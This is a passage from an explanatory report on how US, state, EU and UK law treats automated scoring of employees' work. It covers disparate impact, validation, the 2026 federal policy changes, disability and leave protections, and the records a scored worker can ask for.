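An employer can validate a score against production rates, absenteeism or length of service without a full job analysis, if it can show that these matter to the job. A score that penalises leave could pass this test because it may correlate very well with absenteeism. If a fairness study isn't feasible, for example because a group is too small, the employer can usually keep using a score that is otherwise valid.

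### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Ortutay and Olson report that the EEOC then dropped discrimination cases it had brought for some workers. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also renounced disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

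On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Guidelines, was unconstitutional because it pushed employers to make decisions by race. Its main example was New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

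Under the opinion, an employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove both that the practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. The opinion also objects to the burden of validation, which by its count includes 34 essential documentation requirements for a correlation study alone. That complaint is partly fair, since few small firms could meet those requirements without a specialist. But on this reading, scoring workers by their email counts would probably be lawful even without evidence that the counts measured their work. In a Justice Department press release, the acting attorney general said that businesses could now "hire based on performance". That claim assumes that their measures reflect performance, which validation is meant to check.

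New Haven faced a real dilemma, but an employer can often correct a score without considering race. For example, if it starts recording client visits, scores rise for everyone who makes them. Under the opinion, however, even a neutral change is discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that finds an error by comparing groups should therefore keep evidence that the new score measures the work better.

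The opinion did not change the statute. It binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out, and workers can still bring their own disparate-impact suits. It also does not address age discrimination, for which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under a separate law.

The future of the Guidelines is unsettled. As of July, the EEOC planned to publish its final decision to rescind them in November 2026, and the decision was to take effect in January 2027 (National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026)). The proposal had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the Guidelines remain in the federal code. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed them from its own hiring rules but still requires employment practices to be job-related.

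Employers would still have to justify a score that has a disparate impact after rescission. According to the National Law Review article, they would lose an officially recognised way of doing so, though courts might continue to use the same principles. An employer that threw away its validation studies could have no defence.

### State and city rules

Several states and cities have their own rules on automated decisions, which differ in what they cover and when they start.

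| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Prohibit automated systems that discriminate, including through unjustified disparate impact; employers must keep the data for four years |
| California privacy regulations | Duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal, where technology replaces human judgement |
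| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | In force since January 2026 | Prohibits AI with a discriminatory effect in decisions such as promotion and dismissal; requires notice |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Notice, information after an adverse decision, and human review |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit of hiring and promotion tools, with a published summary |

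Illinois also prohibits employers from using postcodes as proxies for protected groups. California's civil rights regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did. A California bill, AB 1018, proposed making testing mandatory, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*.

Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before the Act took effect. The Act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. Morrison Foerster (2026) lists both duties among those removed. The new law is still broad. Lowenstein Sandler notes that its definition of automated decision-making expressly includes "rankings" and "scores", and the law firm Proskauer advises employers to check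 the tools they use for promotion, pay and performance management.

A score falls under the Colorado law if it materially influences a major decision, even if a manager makes the final choice. Employers must keep the relevant records for at least three years. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law (Argento, Gordon and Wang, *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*). An employee who gets no review can therefore complain but can't sue under it. The start date depends on a legal challenge by the AI company xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

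New York City's audit is easy to check but reveals little about measurement error. For a tool that produces scores, auditors compare the share of each race and sex that scores above the median for everyone. In the example where the system under-recorded group B's work, 60% of A and 40% of B would score above the median if the groups were equal in size, a ratio of 0.67. In the example where B's scores were noisier, half of each group would score above the median, so the audit would show no disparity even though B's layoff rate was more than double A's. The city's law doesn't apply to layoffs, and it requires no comparison by disability.

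### Disability and leave

Disability and leave laws are better suited to dealing with faulty activity scores than laws against race and sex discrimination are, because they can require an employer to correct one person's score. In the earlier example, the errors in 12 disabled employees' scores averaged out to zero, but under the Americans with Disabilities Act, each of the six whose scores were too low could still ask for an adjustment.

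That law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for an employee's known limitations unless this would cause undue hardship. It also requires that when an employee has impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, an employment test reflect the ability it is supposed to measure rather than the impairment, unless the impaired skill is what the test is meant to measure. A court might not consider a keystroke count a "test", but the duty to accommodate would still apply, and the employer could satisfy it by counting finished reports instead.

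The duty has limits. The employee usually has to tell the employer about the problem, and the employer doesn't have to lower a production standard that it applies to everyone. If the employee has suitable equipment and the score measures their output correctly, a low score may be lawful grounds for action. The Guidelines don't apply here because they exclude disability and age.

The law on absence is simpler. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year, and employers can't treat that leave as a "negative factor" in a layoff or any other employment decision, according to Carlton Fields. Choosing whom to lay off by total output, as in the earlier example of 12 weeks' leave, would count the leave against the person who took it.

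EEOC disability guidance from 2002 gives a similar example. A company automatically dismisses anyone whose yearly sales are more than 25% below the median, including a salesperson who took five months' leave as an accommodation. Someone who sold at the median rate for the other seven months would finish 42% below the median. The EEOC concluded that the company had to judge her on the months she worked.

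An employer may lay off someone who has taken leave, but it has to show that it would have laid them off anyway. One way to show this is to recalculate the ranking with the leave excluded. Federal regulations allow an employer to refuse a bonus for reaching a production target if the employee missed the target because of family or medical leave, as long as it treats comparable kinds of leave the same way. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act also gives employees who are pregnant or recovering from childbirth a right to reasonable accommodation.

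### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, heart rates or typing rhythm. The ban doesn't cover software that infers mood from the words in a message, and it probably doesn't cover a model that uses only phone location and screen unlocks. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't use the medical exception to monitor stress in general or to look for burnout.

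The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate workers' performance, or inform decisions about promotion and dismissal, as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for bias, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the systems and tell workers before using them. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 put the date for employment systems back to 2 December 2027. A tool that only counts emails probably isn't AI under the Act's definition, so these duties may not apply to it.

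The rules require developers to look for bias but, as Ceccon and colleagues note, do not define how they should detect or reduce it. A developer could compare a model's predictions with its labels, find no difference between groups, and miss label-choice bias.

Data-protection law applies to simple counts as well as to AI. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can get a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and have mistakes corrected. Employers generally can't rely on automation alone to make significant decisions about people. Where an exception applies, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract, the person can usually demand human intervention and challenge the decision.

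This rule covers decisions made by automated systems alone, so an employer might try to avoid it by having a manager approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

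People who work through apps, such as delivery riders, have more specific protection under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms can't process data about workers' emotional state or collect data while workers are off the job. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for a review and must receive a written answer within two weeks. People who work for ordinary employers don't get these rights from the directive, even if software scores them in much the same way.

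The United Kingdom has kept people's rights to access and correct their data, but it relaxed its limits on automated decisions in 2026. Employers can now make more decisions without human involvement if they tell people, let them respond and provide human review on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled employees. It also prohibits them from treating someone badly because of something that results from a disability, unless they can justify it. A low score caused by disability-related absence could count as such a result.

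### What a scored person can ask for

Someone who doubts a score should ask for specific facts, because a general complaint is easy to answer with a vague assurance. The table lists what to request and which laws may help.

| Request | Why it matters | Where the law may help |
|---|---|---|
| The data and the score | Work may be missing or entries wrong | Access rights in the EU, the UK and California |
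| The scoring period | It may include leave or an old job | Access rights; evidence in a leave claim |
| How the score treats absences | Dividing by weeks worked may not be enough | American leave and disability law; British equality law |
| Validity evidence | The score may not measure the job | The employer's defence in a disparate-impact case |
| Error rates by group | The score may be less accurate for some people | Seldom available outside a lawsuit |
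| Human review | A person may know what the log missed | The EU and UK; Colorado from January 2027 |

An employee back from 12 weeks' leave could ask for the dates the score covered, the weekly figures, and a new score that excludes the leave and the first four weeks back. The most useful follow-up question is whether the new score would have changed the decision.

In the United States, a worker who wants to sue under Title VII or the Americans with Disabilities Act must usually file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the decision, or 300 days where a state agency enforces a similar law. Internal appeals don't normally extend the deadline.

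Secrecy is a common obstacle to contesting a score. In Houston, the vendor's trade secrets prevented teachers from checking their scores. The EU court's 2025 ruling handles this better by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. American workers may have to sue before they can see such evidence, and many have agreed not to go to court.

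Carlton Fields notes that arbitration agreements like Meta's lead to individual, confidential hearings. These are better suited to a claim that an employer miscounted one person's leave than to a disparate-impact claim, which needs figures for hundreds of people. The EEOC can still sue because it isn't a party to these agreements, but it is now unlikely to bring a disparate-impact case.

Demographic data may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 for a proposal to end annual workforce demographic reports, arguing that they are unnecessary for enforcement and may encourage discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Without the reports it would be harder to see which groups hold which jobs, but they contain no scores and so cannot show whether a score is biased. A separate plan to drop the Guidelines' record-keeping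 rules matters more for measurement, because those rules make employers keep the data needed to compare the results of selection procedures by race and sex.

Employers that keep making these comparisons may not share them. The National Law Review article recommends that they continue analysing their workforce data, but through lawyers, so that the results are legally privileged. This could encourage firms to look for errors they would otherwise be afraid to find. But an employer could then know its score is less accurate for one group while the people in that group have no way to find out.
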